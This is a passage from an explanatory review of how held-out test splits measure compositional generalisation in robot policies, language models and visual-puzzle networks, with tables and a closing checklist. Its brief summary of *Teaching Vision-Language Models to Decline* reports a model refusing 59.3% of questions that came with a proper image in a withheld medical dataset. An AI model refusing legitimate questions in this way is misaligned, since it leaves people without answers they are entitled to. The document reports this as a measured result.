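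One remedy separates the choice of where to act from the skill of acting. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ReGuide, which raised success on new combinations of familiar elements by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and up to 75 points on a real robot, without reducing performance on standard tasks.

### Familiar skills in longer tasks

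*RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) withheld sequences of skills. Simulated robots trained on ten single skills, such as opening a drawer or putting a block into an open drawer. They then had to complete 12 combined tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a block into it. Many tests also changed colours, textures, lighting or camera position.

When the robots received only the overall instruction, none of the four policies completed more than 0.6% of the combined tasks. The researchers then added a rule-based planner, which detects when one step has ended and issues the instruction for the next. The table shows the percentage of combined tasks completed with the planner. Each column adds to the training data used in the previous one.

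| Policy | Single skills | Plus varied single skills | Plus four combined tasks | Plus varied combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 28.1 | 28.7 | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 0.4 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 33.5 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

π0.5's score of 0% on the combined tasks is lower than its single-skill error rate would predict. After training on single skills, it succeeded on about half of the single-skill tests. Several of the combined tasks need only two skills, so if each skill succeeded independently, it would complete those tasks about a quarter of the time. Unless the failures were concentrated in the skills these tasks use, performing skills in sequence caused additional failures. A later skill starts with the arm and objects in different positions than it would alone, which may have been enough to make it fail.

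The last two columns include the four combined tasks used in training. π0 and π0.5 failed almost completely on the other eight. If all of π0.5's 10.5% came from the four training tasks, its success rate on them was roughly a third.

RVT-2 did much better than π0 and π0.5 when trained without combined tasks, so the failure was not inevitable. It uses four cameras and predicts only the gripper's next key position, whereas the π models use two cameras and predict the full movement. The π models had far more robot pretraining, so other parts of the design seem to have mattered more in this comparison, though the researchers did not vary them one at a time.

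Choosing the next step was also difficult. When Chen and colleagues replaced the rule-based planner with a pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned on the single skills, RVT-2's success rate fell from 28.1% to 0%. The new planner predicted the correct next step for 46.6% of images from single-skill tasks and 15.3% of images from tasks that combined skills.

The training data for π0.5 included 40 demonstrations of each of four skills and a few demonstrations of one of the four combined tasks. On a real robot, the model completed 17.5% of combined tasks without a planner and 47.5% with a rule-based planner.

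### How much pretraining helps

MESA, a simulated benchmark from November 2026, allows a closer comparison of different kinds of pretraining. Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same 7,000 demonstrations of 70 single-arm tasks and 6,833 demonstrations of 57 two-arm tasks. PG-FM and π0 have the same architecture and both build on a pretrained vision-language model, but only π0 had further pretraining on robot data. The researchers also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a large general-purpose model, which controlled the two arms through software commands without fine-tuning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

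| Test | PG-FM | π0 | π0.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm: trained tasks | 30.7 | 43.1 | 62.8 | – |
| One arm: new combinations | 17.7 | 27.5 | 46.7 | – |
| One arm: new kinds of object | 7.7 | 11.6 | 26.4 | – |
| Two arms: trained tasks | 43.8 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 41.2 |
| Two arms: new combinations | 17.9 | 18.4 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| Two arms: new kinds of object | 10.9 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 52.4 |

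Robot pretraining helped π0 on one-arm tasks but made almost no difference on two-arm tasks. The newer π0.5 did better in every row of the table, and on one-arm tasks it was about three quarters as successful on new combinations as on trained tasks. Some of those tests are longer than the training tasks, so part of the remaining drop may come from difficulty rather than novelty.

The comparison with SmolVLA is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of scale. π0.5 could have done well on new combinations because of its size, its pretraining or the variety in the MESA demonstrations. Each demonstration has its own scene and its own set of other objects, which makes a rule based on location much less useful during training.

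Wilcox and colleagues also measured how often the robot completed the requested task, counting only trials in which it completed some task. For π0.5 with one arm, this was 88% on trained tasks, 82% on new combinations and 44% on new kinds of object. Together with the success rates, the last figure implies that π0.5 completed a wrong task in about a third of the trials with new kinds of object, more often than it completed the right one. It could still move objects, but it often failed to identify which object the instruction referred to.

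GPT-6.1-Sol had no such drop. Its higher score on new kinds of object may partly reflect the mix of tasks, since it was much better at picking up and placing objects (64.1%) than at passing them from one arm to the other (26.5%). These objects were also not withheld from it in the same sense, because it was not fine-tuned and its pretraining data is unknown. Still, it beat every fine-tuned model on this test, so their difficulty with unfamiliar objects does not extend to the largest current models.

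### Adding variety to fine-tuning

In MESA, fine-tuning π0.5 on a wider variety of tasks did not reliably help. Adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 more tasks, with the number of training steps fixed, changed its success rate from 46.7% to 45.6% on new combinations and from 26.4% to 23.0% on new kinds of object. Neither change was statistically significant.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found large gains from training on more varied tasks when π0.5 learned from its own attempts. The robot had to pick up objects in simulated homes. Training covered between 1 and 144 tasks, and the largest set had 12 objects in 12 scenes each. The test used six objects that were not in the training tasks.

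The most successful methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward an action will eventually lead to. The robot can then use the critic in two ways:

- It generates 32 possible actions and carries out the one the critic rates highest. The policy itself does not change.
- A method called OGPO adjusts the policy so that it produces highly rated actions more often.

Training π0.5 on a single task improved its performance on that task but made it worse at picking up unseen objects. As the number of training tasks grew, it became better at this instead, with gains of up to 39 percentage points on unseen objects and 58 points on trained objects in unseen scenes. Training it only to imitate the robot's own successful attempts produced much less generalisation.

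Training on more objects helped with both new objects and new scenes, but training on one object in more scenes hardly helped with new objects. Korniak and colleagues think this is because different objects require different grasps, while a new scene mostly changes how things look. For example, performance on forks and knives improved once training included spatulas, which need a similar grasp.

Performance on one category can get worse even when the average improves. With OGPO, success on wine bottles was only 12% even after training on 144 tasks, well below its level before training. Choosing among 32 actions without changing the policy raised success to 44%. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks have less in common, the researchers found forgetting but no similar improvement on unseen tasks.

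Several differences might explain the contrast with MESA. MESA's extra data consisted of demonstrations to imitate, while these robots learned from success and failure. The tasks that produced these gains were also all variations on picking something up, so a new object still required much of the same skill. And π0.5 already succeeded on some of these tasks before the extra training, which gave it successes to learn from.

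### Theory of mind in a small language model

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried to teach it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for following the required format.

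The training questions came from three datasets, with 900 examples from each. HiToM has template-based stories in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult. The researchers trained seven versions of the model, one for each combination of these datasets, and withheld a fourth dataset, OpenToM, from all of them. The table compares the model before training, when it reasoned step by step, with the version trained on all three datasets. Scores are percentages.

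| Test | In training? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | yes | 57.5 | 81.1 |
| FANToM, two-option questions | yes | 27.0 | 92.0 |
| HiToM, first to third order | yes | 47.8 | 78.1 |
| HiToM, fourth order | no | 34.2 | 90.8 |
| FANToM, list questions | no | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| OpenToM | no | 59.2 | 59.4 |

OpenToM scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.8% across all seven versions. With about 600 questions, these differences from 59.2% could easily be sampling error. The results are consistent with a gain of a few points, but not with one close to the improvement on the trained datasets.

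The list questions use the same FANToM conversations, but require the model to name every character who knows a fact or could answer a question, rather than choose between two options. The version trained only on FANToM scored 91.5% on two-option questions but 40.9% on lists, slightly below the untrained model. Sarangi and Salam infer that it learned a fixed mapping from the context and question type to an answer, rather than learning to track what each character knows. The scores fit this explanation, but list questions are also harder because they require judging several characters at once.

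Fourth-order questions, such as what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks, seem to contradict this. After training only on shorter chains, the model's score on them still rose to 90.8%, or 94.2% when it trained on HiToM alone. But the HiToM-only model scored higher on longer chains, with 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second-order and 86.7% on third-order. A model that followed the characters' beliefs should do worse on longer chains.

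Training on one order at a time gives further evidence of a shortcut. A version trained only on fourth-order questions scored 85.8% on them, but its score on first-order questions fell from 65.8% before training to 35.0%. HiToM's templates may provide a cue that becomes more reliable as the chain of beliefs gets longer, though Sarangi and Salam did not identify it. One possible cue is the timing of events. A belief nested through four people can include only what all four could have witnessed, so an early location of the object may often be the right answer.

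These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and fairly small training sets. They do not show that larger models lack theory of mind or would respond the same way to the same training.

### Leaving out one planning domain at a time

In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a pretrained language model's internal representations would help a small network transfer between planning domains. Their nine domains include stacking blocks, carrying cars by ferry and delivering packages. The task is to predict the situation that an action will produce.

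Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, converts written descriptions of the current situation and the action into lists of numbers called embeddings. This model stays fixed while a network with fewer than 500,000 parameters learns to predict the embedding of the next situation. The network then ranks 128 candidate situations by their similarity to its prediction. A prediction counts as correct if the true situation is in the top five, so random guessing would be correct 3.9% of the time (5/128).

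| Training data | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same problems | new transitions | 99.7% |
| Same domain | new problems | 54.6% |
| All nine domains | new problems | 37.2% |
| Eight other domains | withheld domain | 9.2% |
| One other domain | withheld domain | 6.6% |

Training on eight other domains was only 2.6 points better than training on one. The gap between new problems and new domains is probably larger than the table shows, because the wrong candidates for new problems came from the same problem and were harder to rule out.

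Adding training domains could lower the score. A network trained only on the ferry domain scored 22.3% on package delivery, which also involves moving things between locations. A network trained on all eight other domains, including ferry, scored 15.8%. The unrelated domains may have made the network learn less of what the two transport domains have in common.

The networks scored near chance even on problems that a simple rule could often solve. In three of the domains, with wrong candidates drawn from the whole domain, predicting that nothing would change scored 73.7%, while the networks averaged 10.4% on those domains when they were withheld. The networks had apparently learned to transform the embeddings in a way that worked for the training domains but discarded useful information in the new one.

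Much of the problem comes from the embeddings. In one of the smaller embedding models tested, descriptions before and after an action had almost identical embeddings, because most of the text stayed the same. Shlomi and colleagues also gave the same small network simple counts of short letter sequences. Its score on new problems in three familiar domains rose from 56.8% to 79.4%.

GPT-5.4, given the same kind of candidates and no training on the task, ranked the right one first in 44% of ferry questions and 92% of package-delivery questions, compared with 1.8% and 3.3% for the small networks when those domains were withheld. The small networks' failure therefore does not show that a large language model cannot plan in a new domain. However, GPT-5.4's pretraining data may well have included these standard problems, so its success is not evidence of transfer to a domain it had never encountered.

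### Fine-tuning that carried over

Other studies that left out a domain found much smaller losses. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that checks whether a web agent's actions comply with a given policy. When trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, the model averaged 90.8% accuracy, compared with about 93% on the domains it was trained on.

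*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a similar test with ten domains. The training was meant to stop a model from answering questions about an image when the image does not support an answer. On eight of the ten domains, a model that had not trained on the domain did about as well as one that had. However, on one withheld medical dataset, the model refused 59.3% of questions that came with the proper image.

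In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a model on sports scenarios also reduced its errors on healthcare scenarios. In both, the model had to estimate hidden quantities from a few observations. The same program generated both sets, so they probably shared more structure than their subjects suggest.

In these three studies, the withheld category covers a different subject but involves largely the same operation. SmolVLA's shortcut, by contrast, gave the wrong answer on every withheld pairing. A small drop in performance on a new subject therefore does not predict how well a model will do when its shortcut gives wrong answers on the withheld category.

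Varied training problems also helped language models trained by reinforcement learning. *RLVE* (2025) describes training four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, which are programs that set problems and check the answers. All four models performed better on 50 withheld environments when they were trained on more environments. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 problems from four kinds of programming exercise improved more on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems.

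Adding environments can help less as they begin to overlap. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to use software tools. Their performance on unseen tool tasks improved more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, though the second step's smaller size may explain some of the difference.

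## How the choice of split can create or hide a failure

A score on a withheld category depends on both the network and how researchers divided the data. In AGENT, for example, ToMnet-G scored 5% or 85% on the same type of trial, depending on what else was missing from training. A badly chosen split can produce a score of 0% when there was nothing to learn, or make a real failure look like success.

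### Four runs, no effect and 0% correct

In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment that compares two conditions, A and B. It has four runs, each with one trial of A and one of B. People may respond differently to the second trial in a run, so the researcher counterbalances the order by putting A first in two runs and B first in the other two.

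Suppose the conditions have no effect at all. The measurement is 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second.

| Run | Order | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | B, A | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | B, A | 20 | 10 |
| Average | | 15 | 15 |

The averages are equal, so a standard statistical comparison such as a t-test correctly shows no difference. But suppose the researcher instead trains a classifier to tell A from B, using three runs for training and the fourth for testing, and withholds each run in turn. With run 1 withheld, the training averages are

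- A: (10 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 16.7
- B: (20 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 13.3

The classifier learns that values above 15 mean A. But in run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so both answers are wrong. The same happens with run 2. When run 3 or 4 is withheld, the training averages and the test values both swap places, so both answers are wrong again. All eight answers are wrong, for a score of 0%, although a classifier with nothing to learn should score about 50%.

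Two of the four runs have A first and two have B first, so order and condition are unrelated across all four runs, but not across any three. If a run with A first is withheld, B comes first in two of the three training runs, so the training data links order to condition in the opposite way from the test run.

Adding runs weakens the link but doesn't remove it. With 2m runs, the two training averages differ by 10/(2m − 1), which is 3.3 for four runs and 0.5 for twenty. Without noise, even a tiny difference in the wrong direction gives 0% accuracy. Noise moves the score towards 50%, but it can remain significantly below chance, and adding participants makes the effect easier to detect. Görgen and colleagues found significant below-chance accuracy of this kind in real scans of 17 people with six runs each.

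A predictor that Kohavi described in 1995 ignores the measurements and always gives the most common label in the training data. Suppose there are ten examples of A and ten of B, and the researcher withholds one example at a time. When the withheld example is an A, nine As and ten Bs remain, so the predictor answers B. For the same reason, it answers A when the withheld example is a B. It scores 0% because of how the data was split, not because of anything it learned about A or B.

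The CD-3 split in Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task creates a similar imbalance, because the more common training answer in each context is wrong in every withheld case. The four-run example has no rule to learn, but a correct rule does fit the CD-3 training data, so the low scores show that networks failed to learn it. Anti-learning also causes below-chance scores, but it comes from the data rather than from how researchers divide them.

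### Running the same analysis on other data

Görgen and colleagues recommend repeating the exact training and testing procedure on other data, which can be variables from the experimental design, extra measurements such as reaction times, or random numbers. The table shows the results for the four-run example.

| Data given to the classifier | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The condition itself (A = 1, B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
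| Run number | 50% | 50% |
| Trial number within the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction times that depend only on order | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers | 50% on average | 50% on average |

The researcher could have obtained the result for trial number, which identifies the problem, before scanning anyone. Checking the reaction times with a t-test instead of the method used in the main analysis would have missed the problem, because the t-test would have shown no difference between A and B.

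The approach can also test proposed remedies. Choosing the order of each run at random gives 50% accuracy on average, but no single four-run experiment would score 50%. Three eighths of them would score 0%, half would score 75% and one eighth would score 100%. Withholding two runs at a time, one of each order, works better because the training averages are then both 15 and the accuracy is 50% in every experiment. Balancing the order within each training set also removed the below-chance results from the real scans.

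Unbalanced data can produce false successes too. In each run of another experiment, people pressed a button 12 times with the left index finger and 3 times with the right, and the researchers combined the scans for each finger into one estimate. A classifier seemed to detect which finger had pressed the button, using activity across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood-flow signal could have responded. When Görgen and colleagues put random numbers through the procedure 10,000 times, 33% of the results were statistically significant, instead of the expected 5%. Estimates from 3 presses vary more than estimates from 12, and the classifier had used this difference. With equal numbers of presses, 5.4% of the results were significant.

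Researchers could run a similar check before training a large network by training a simple classifier on one suspected cue, such as the context in Lippl and Stachenfeld's task, and testing it on the withheld category. A score near 0% would indicate that any network relying on that cue will score below chance.

### When the hard cases are all in training

A split can also make a withheld category look easier than the training data. Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, describe robot tasks as sequences of operations such as approaching, grasping and lifting an object. They trained a transformer on 600 sequences to predict the movement each operation produces, and tested it on orders of operations missing from training. The mean squared error was 0.044 on familiar orders but only 0.012 on new ones. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the error was lower on new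 orders every time.

Debnath and Roy Choudhury first checked whether the new sequences were shorter. The familiar sequences had three, four or five operations, and the new ones had four or eight. At four operations, the only length in both sets, the error was 0.171 on the familiar sequences and 0.012 on the new ones, so length did not explain the difference.

The difference came from one operation, rotating a tool, which occurred in one of the three training templates and in none of the withheld ones. Rotation is hard to predict because its axis is chosen at random in each scene, whereas the other movements follow from where the objects are. Among 100 test sequences, the 27 with a rotation had an average error of 0.181, compared with 0.001 for the other 73.

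Leaving out the rotations reverses the original conclusion. The 100 sequences appear to be the familiar test set, since the withheld templates contain no rotations. If so, the error without rotations was 0.001 on familiar orders and 0.012 on new ones, about twelve times as high. The network probably got worse on new orders, and the averages hid it. The comparison is imperfect because the remaining familiar sequences have three or five operations and the new ones have four or eight. But extra length is unlikely to explain the higher error, since new sequences of only four operations also had an error of 0.012.

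Debnath and Roy Choudhury suggest withholding rotation as well. The choice of measure also matters, because the network identified the correct rule for every operation in both sets and would have scored 100% on that alone. The same was true in a companion test on robot bodies, even though the error in placing parts rose from 0.0002 to 0.043 on bodies with more legs and segments than any in training.

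### New sequences with familiar results

A sequence of operations withheld from training can still give the same result as one the model trained on. In the letter study by Zhao and colleagues, for example, APPL becomes CCYN whether f1 (the 13-place shift) or f2 (moving the first letter to the end) comes first. A model trained on one order can therefore answer correctly when tested on the other, even if it ignores the order in the request.

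Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition-equivalent on a set of inputs if both produce the same output for every input in the set. To measure how much this equivalence affects test scores, they trained small transformers on two sets of operations.

- **Letter replacement:** six random tables, each replacing every letter with another. The researchers compared the sequences on 1,000 strings and found no two that were equivalent.
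- **Text functions:** sorting letters, extracting vowels, finding the most common letter, shifting letters forward, joining two strings and listing their distinct letters. Many different sequences of these give the same output, at least for some strings.

Some models learned to give only the final output, and others learned to write the intermediate outputs too. The researchers trained them on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. With letter replacement, the final-output models scored 0% at every length from two to six operations. With text functions, they solved a substantial share of the new sequences, especially the longer ones. When Pruthi and colleagues added an operation that does nothing, the letter-replacement score rose from 0% to nearly 100%.

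The random split left practically no new functions to test. Six different operations and one do-nothing step can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 ways. The position of the do-nothing step has no effect on the output, so these sequences compute only 720 different functions, with seven versions of each. A test sequence has no equivalent in training only if its other six versions are all in the test set too, which has a probability of roughly 0.2⁶, or 1 in 16,000.

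The researchers then controlled the proportion of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. These are the results for final-output models on sequences of six text functions.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy on test sequences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Gemma-3-1B, a pretrained model, showed the same pattern after fine-tuning. Partial equivalence between sequences also affects accuracy. For this experiment, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences if their outputs matched on as few as 1% of strings. When they required a 95% match instead, accuracy on the supposedly unrelated test sequences was 84%, because many still behaved much like training sequences.

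The 1% standard sorts the sequences into only 14 groups, and sequences in the same group often end with the same operations. Withholding a group can therefore remove a particular ending from training, which may account for some of the drop in the table. The letter-replacement split was random, so it does not have this problem, and accuracy was still 0%.

Models that wrote out intermediate outputs did nearly perfectly on new sequences of the same length, even with letter replacement. This is better evidence of compositional generalisation, because the models had no equivalent sequences to draw on. With text functions, however, these models sometimes reached the right answer through wrong steps, as in the letter study. Their scores for the final answer and the whole working were identical with letter replacement.

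Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of computer programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They chose nine functions, each with six different programs in the benchmark. Accuracy on a function's held-out programs improved substantially when training included other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model was not just recognising names. The programs differed in many ways the researchers could not control, and they do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

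### Operations in unfamiliar positions

Pruthi and colleagues studied a second property of the split, module coverage. This is how well the training data covers the positions and neighbours that each operation has in the test. They measure a shift in positions by

D_pos = (1/k) · Σ D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j)),

where k is the number of operations in a sequence, T_j is the operation in position j and the sum runs over all positions. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are two operations, and one of them comes first in 90% of training sequences but in 10% of test sequences. The divergence for the first position is

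0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76.

It is infinite if an operation appears in a position where it never appeared in training, as with the model that was trained only on f1 followed by f2 and then had to apply f1 twice.

Accuracy fell steadily as the shift in positions grew, including for models that wrote out their steps. Those models also did worse on sequences much longer or shorter than the ones in training. In these sequences, the do-nothing steps used as padding changed which operations appeared in which positions.

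Skewing the positions also reduced the number of distinct sequences from 360 to as few as 50. To separate the two causes, Pruthi and colleagues trained other models on equally few sequences without the skew. The shift in positions accounted for most of the drop with letter replacement, but with text functions, having fewer distinct sequences also contributed.

### Visual puzzles withheld in several ways

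A model's score may change sharply from one split to another, and a single split shows only one of those scores. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, introduced a set of puzzles that shows more of this variation. The puzzles are based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test. Each is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses among eight options, so chance accuracy is 12.5%.

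A program builds each puzzle from one to four rules, each of which combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, the rule "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along the rows or columns. There are 29 possible rules, and the researchers withheld different parts of this system in separate experiments.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for their best network, WReN, which compares the pictures in pairs. The last column gives the accuracy of a different network that was given only the eight answer options of the withheld puzzles.

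| Missing from training | WReN, familiar puzzles | WReN, withheld puzzles | Answer options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kind of puzzle | 63.0 | 62.6 | 22.4 |
| Every second value of colour and size | 79.0 | 64.4 | 18.4 |
| Some pairs of rules | 63.9 | 41.9 | 15.0 |
| Some pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 12.7 |
| Seven of the 29 rules | 63.4 | 19.0 | 11.6 |
| Upper half of colour and size values | 69.3 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
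| All rules about line type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| All rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

WReN could often combine familiar rules in new pairs, but it was much worse at forming a new rule from a familiar relation, object and attribute. When all rules about line type, or all rules about the colour of shapes, were withheld from training, it did no better than the network that was not given the puzzle. It did not score below chance on any split, so the scores give no sign that it consistently applied a rule in reverse.

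Scores on withheld puzzles are not directly comparable across splits because, as Barrett and colleagues warn, the splits differ in difficulty. WReN scored higher with every second value missing from training than with none missing, because halving the number of colours and sizes made the puzzles easier. Its score on familiar puzzles also rose, to 79.0%, which was 14.6 points above its score on the withheld ones, so withholding values did lower its performance.

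The size of the drop in accuracy can be misleading if the withheld rules are unusually hard. When no rules were withheld, WReN solved 80.1% of single-rule puzzles about the number of shapes but 26.4% of those about their size. The researchers reduced this risk by spreading the seven withheld rules over all the attributes.

Training WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as well as choose an answer, raised its accuracy from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairs of rules and from 27.2% to 51.7% on new pairs of attributes. On the seven withheld rules, accuracy rose only from 19.0% to 20.1%, and on the upper half of values it fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. Testing only on new pairs would have made this remedy look much more general than it was.

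Later networks largely solved the ordinary version, in which nothing is withheld. *A Cognitively-Inspired Neural Architecture for Visual Abstract Reasoning* (2023) lists scores of up to 98.4% on it, but did not test its own model on the other splits. In *Triple-CFN* (2024), Song and Yuan reached up to 98% on withheld pairs, but only about 13% to 28% when rules or attributes were withheld or values fell outside the training range. These results come from specialised networks trained on the puzzles, and do not show how today's general-purpose models would do.

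### Finding the answer without the puzzle

The network that saw only the answer options scored 22.4% with nothing withheld, so the options alone revealed a little about the correct answer. They revealed much more in RAVEN, a similar set of puzzles from 2019. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) describes how two research groups found in 2021 that networks shown only RAVEN's answer options scored from just over 70% to more than 90%. Some of these networks scored higher than when they could see the whole puzzle.

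In RAVEN, each wrong option differs from the right one in a single attribute. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a large black square, a small black triangle and a large grey triangle. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so choosing the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer.

Withholding a category of puzzles would not expose this shortcut, because the program would build the withheld puzzles' answer options in the same way. A network could score 90% on them without having learned any of the rules.

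Impartial-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR are versions of RAVEN with rebuilt answer options. Impartial-RAVEN takes three attributes with two values each and uses all eight combinations, so every value appears in exactly four options. RAVEN-FAIR starts with the right answer, then repeatedly picks an existing option at random and changes one attribute to make a new option. Networks given only the answer options scored below 20% on these versions.

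Yang and Kunda point out that RAVEN-FAIR may still contain a weaker clue. The right answer is there from the start, so it has the most opportunities to be copied. On average, about 2.6 of the other options differ from it by a single copying step (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7), compared with 1.75 for an average option. A network that learned to choose the option with the most others one copying step away could do somewhat better than chance.

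### A checklist for building and reading these tests

- **Check the balance of every training set.** In the four-run experiment, order was balanced overall but not after one run was removed.
- **Run the same procedure on suspected cues and random data.** Trial number alone gave 0%, which revealed the problem without any brain scans.
- **Put hard operations on both sides of the split.** In the robot study, rotation occurred only in training and made new sequences look easier than familiar ones.
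- **Compare what sequences do, including partial matches.** Adding a do-nothing step raised accuracy from 0% to nearly 100% without making the models any better at new functions.
- **Count where each component appears.** Pruthi and colleagues' models did worse when operations moved to positions that were rare in training.
- **Withhold several kinds of thing, and report the familiar score for each.** WReN's accuracy on withheld puzzles ranged from 12.5% to 64.4%, and its familiar scores varied too.
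- **Test a model that cannot see the question.** RAVEN's answer options alone were enough for scores above 90%.
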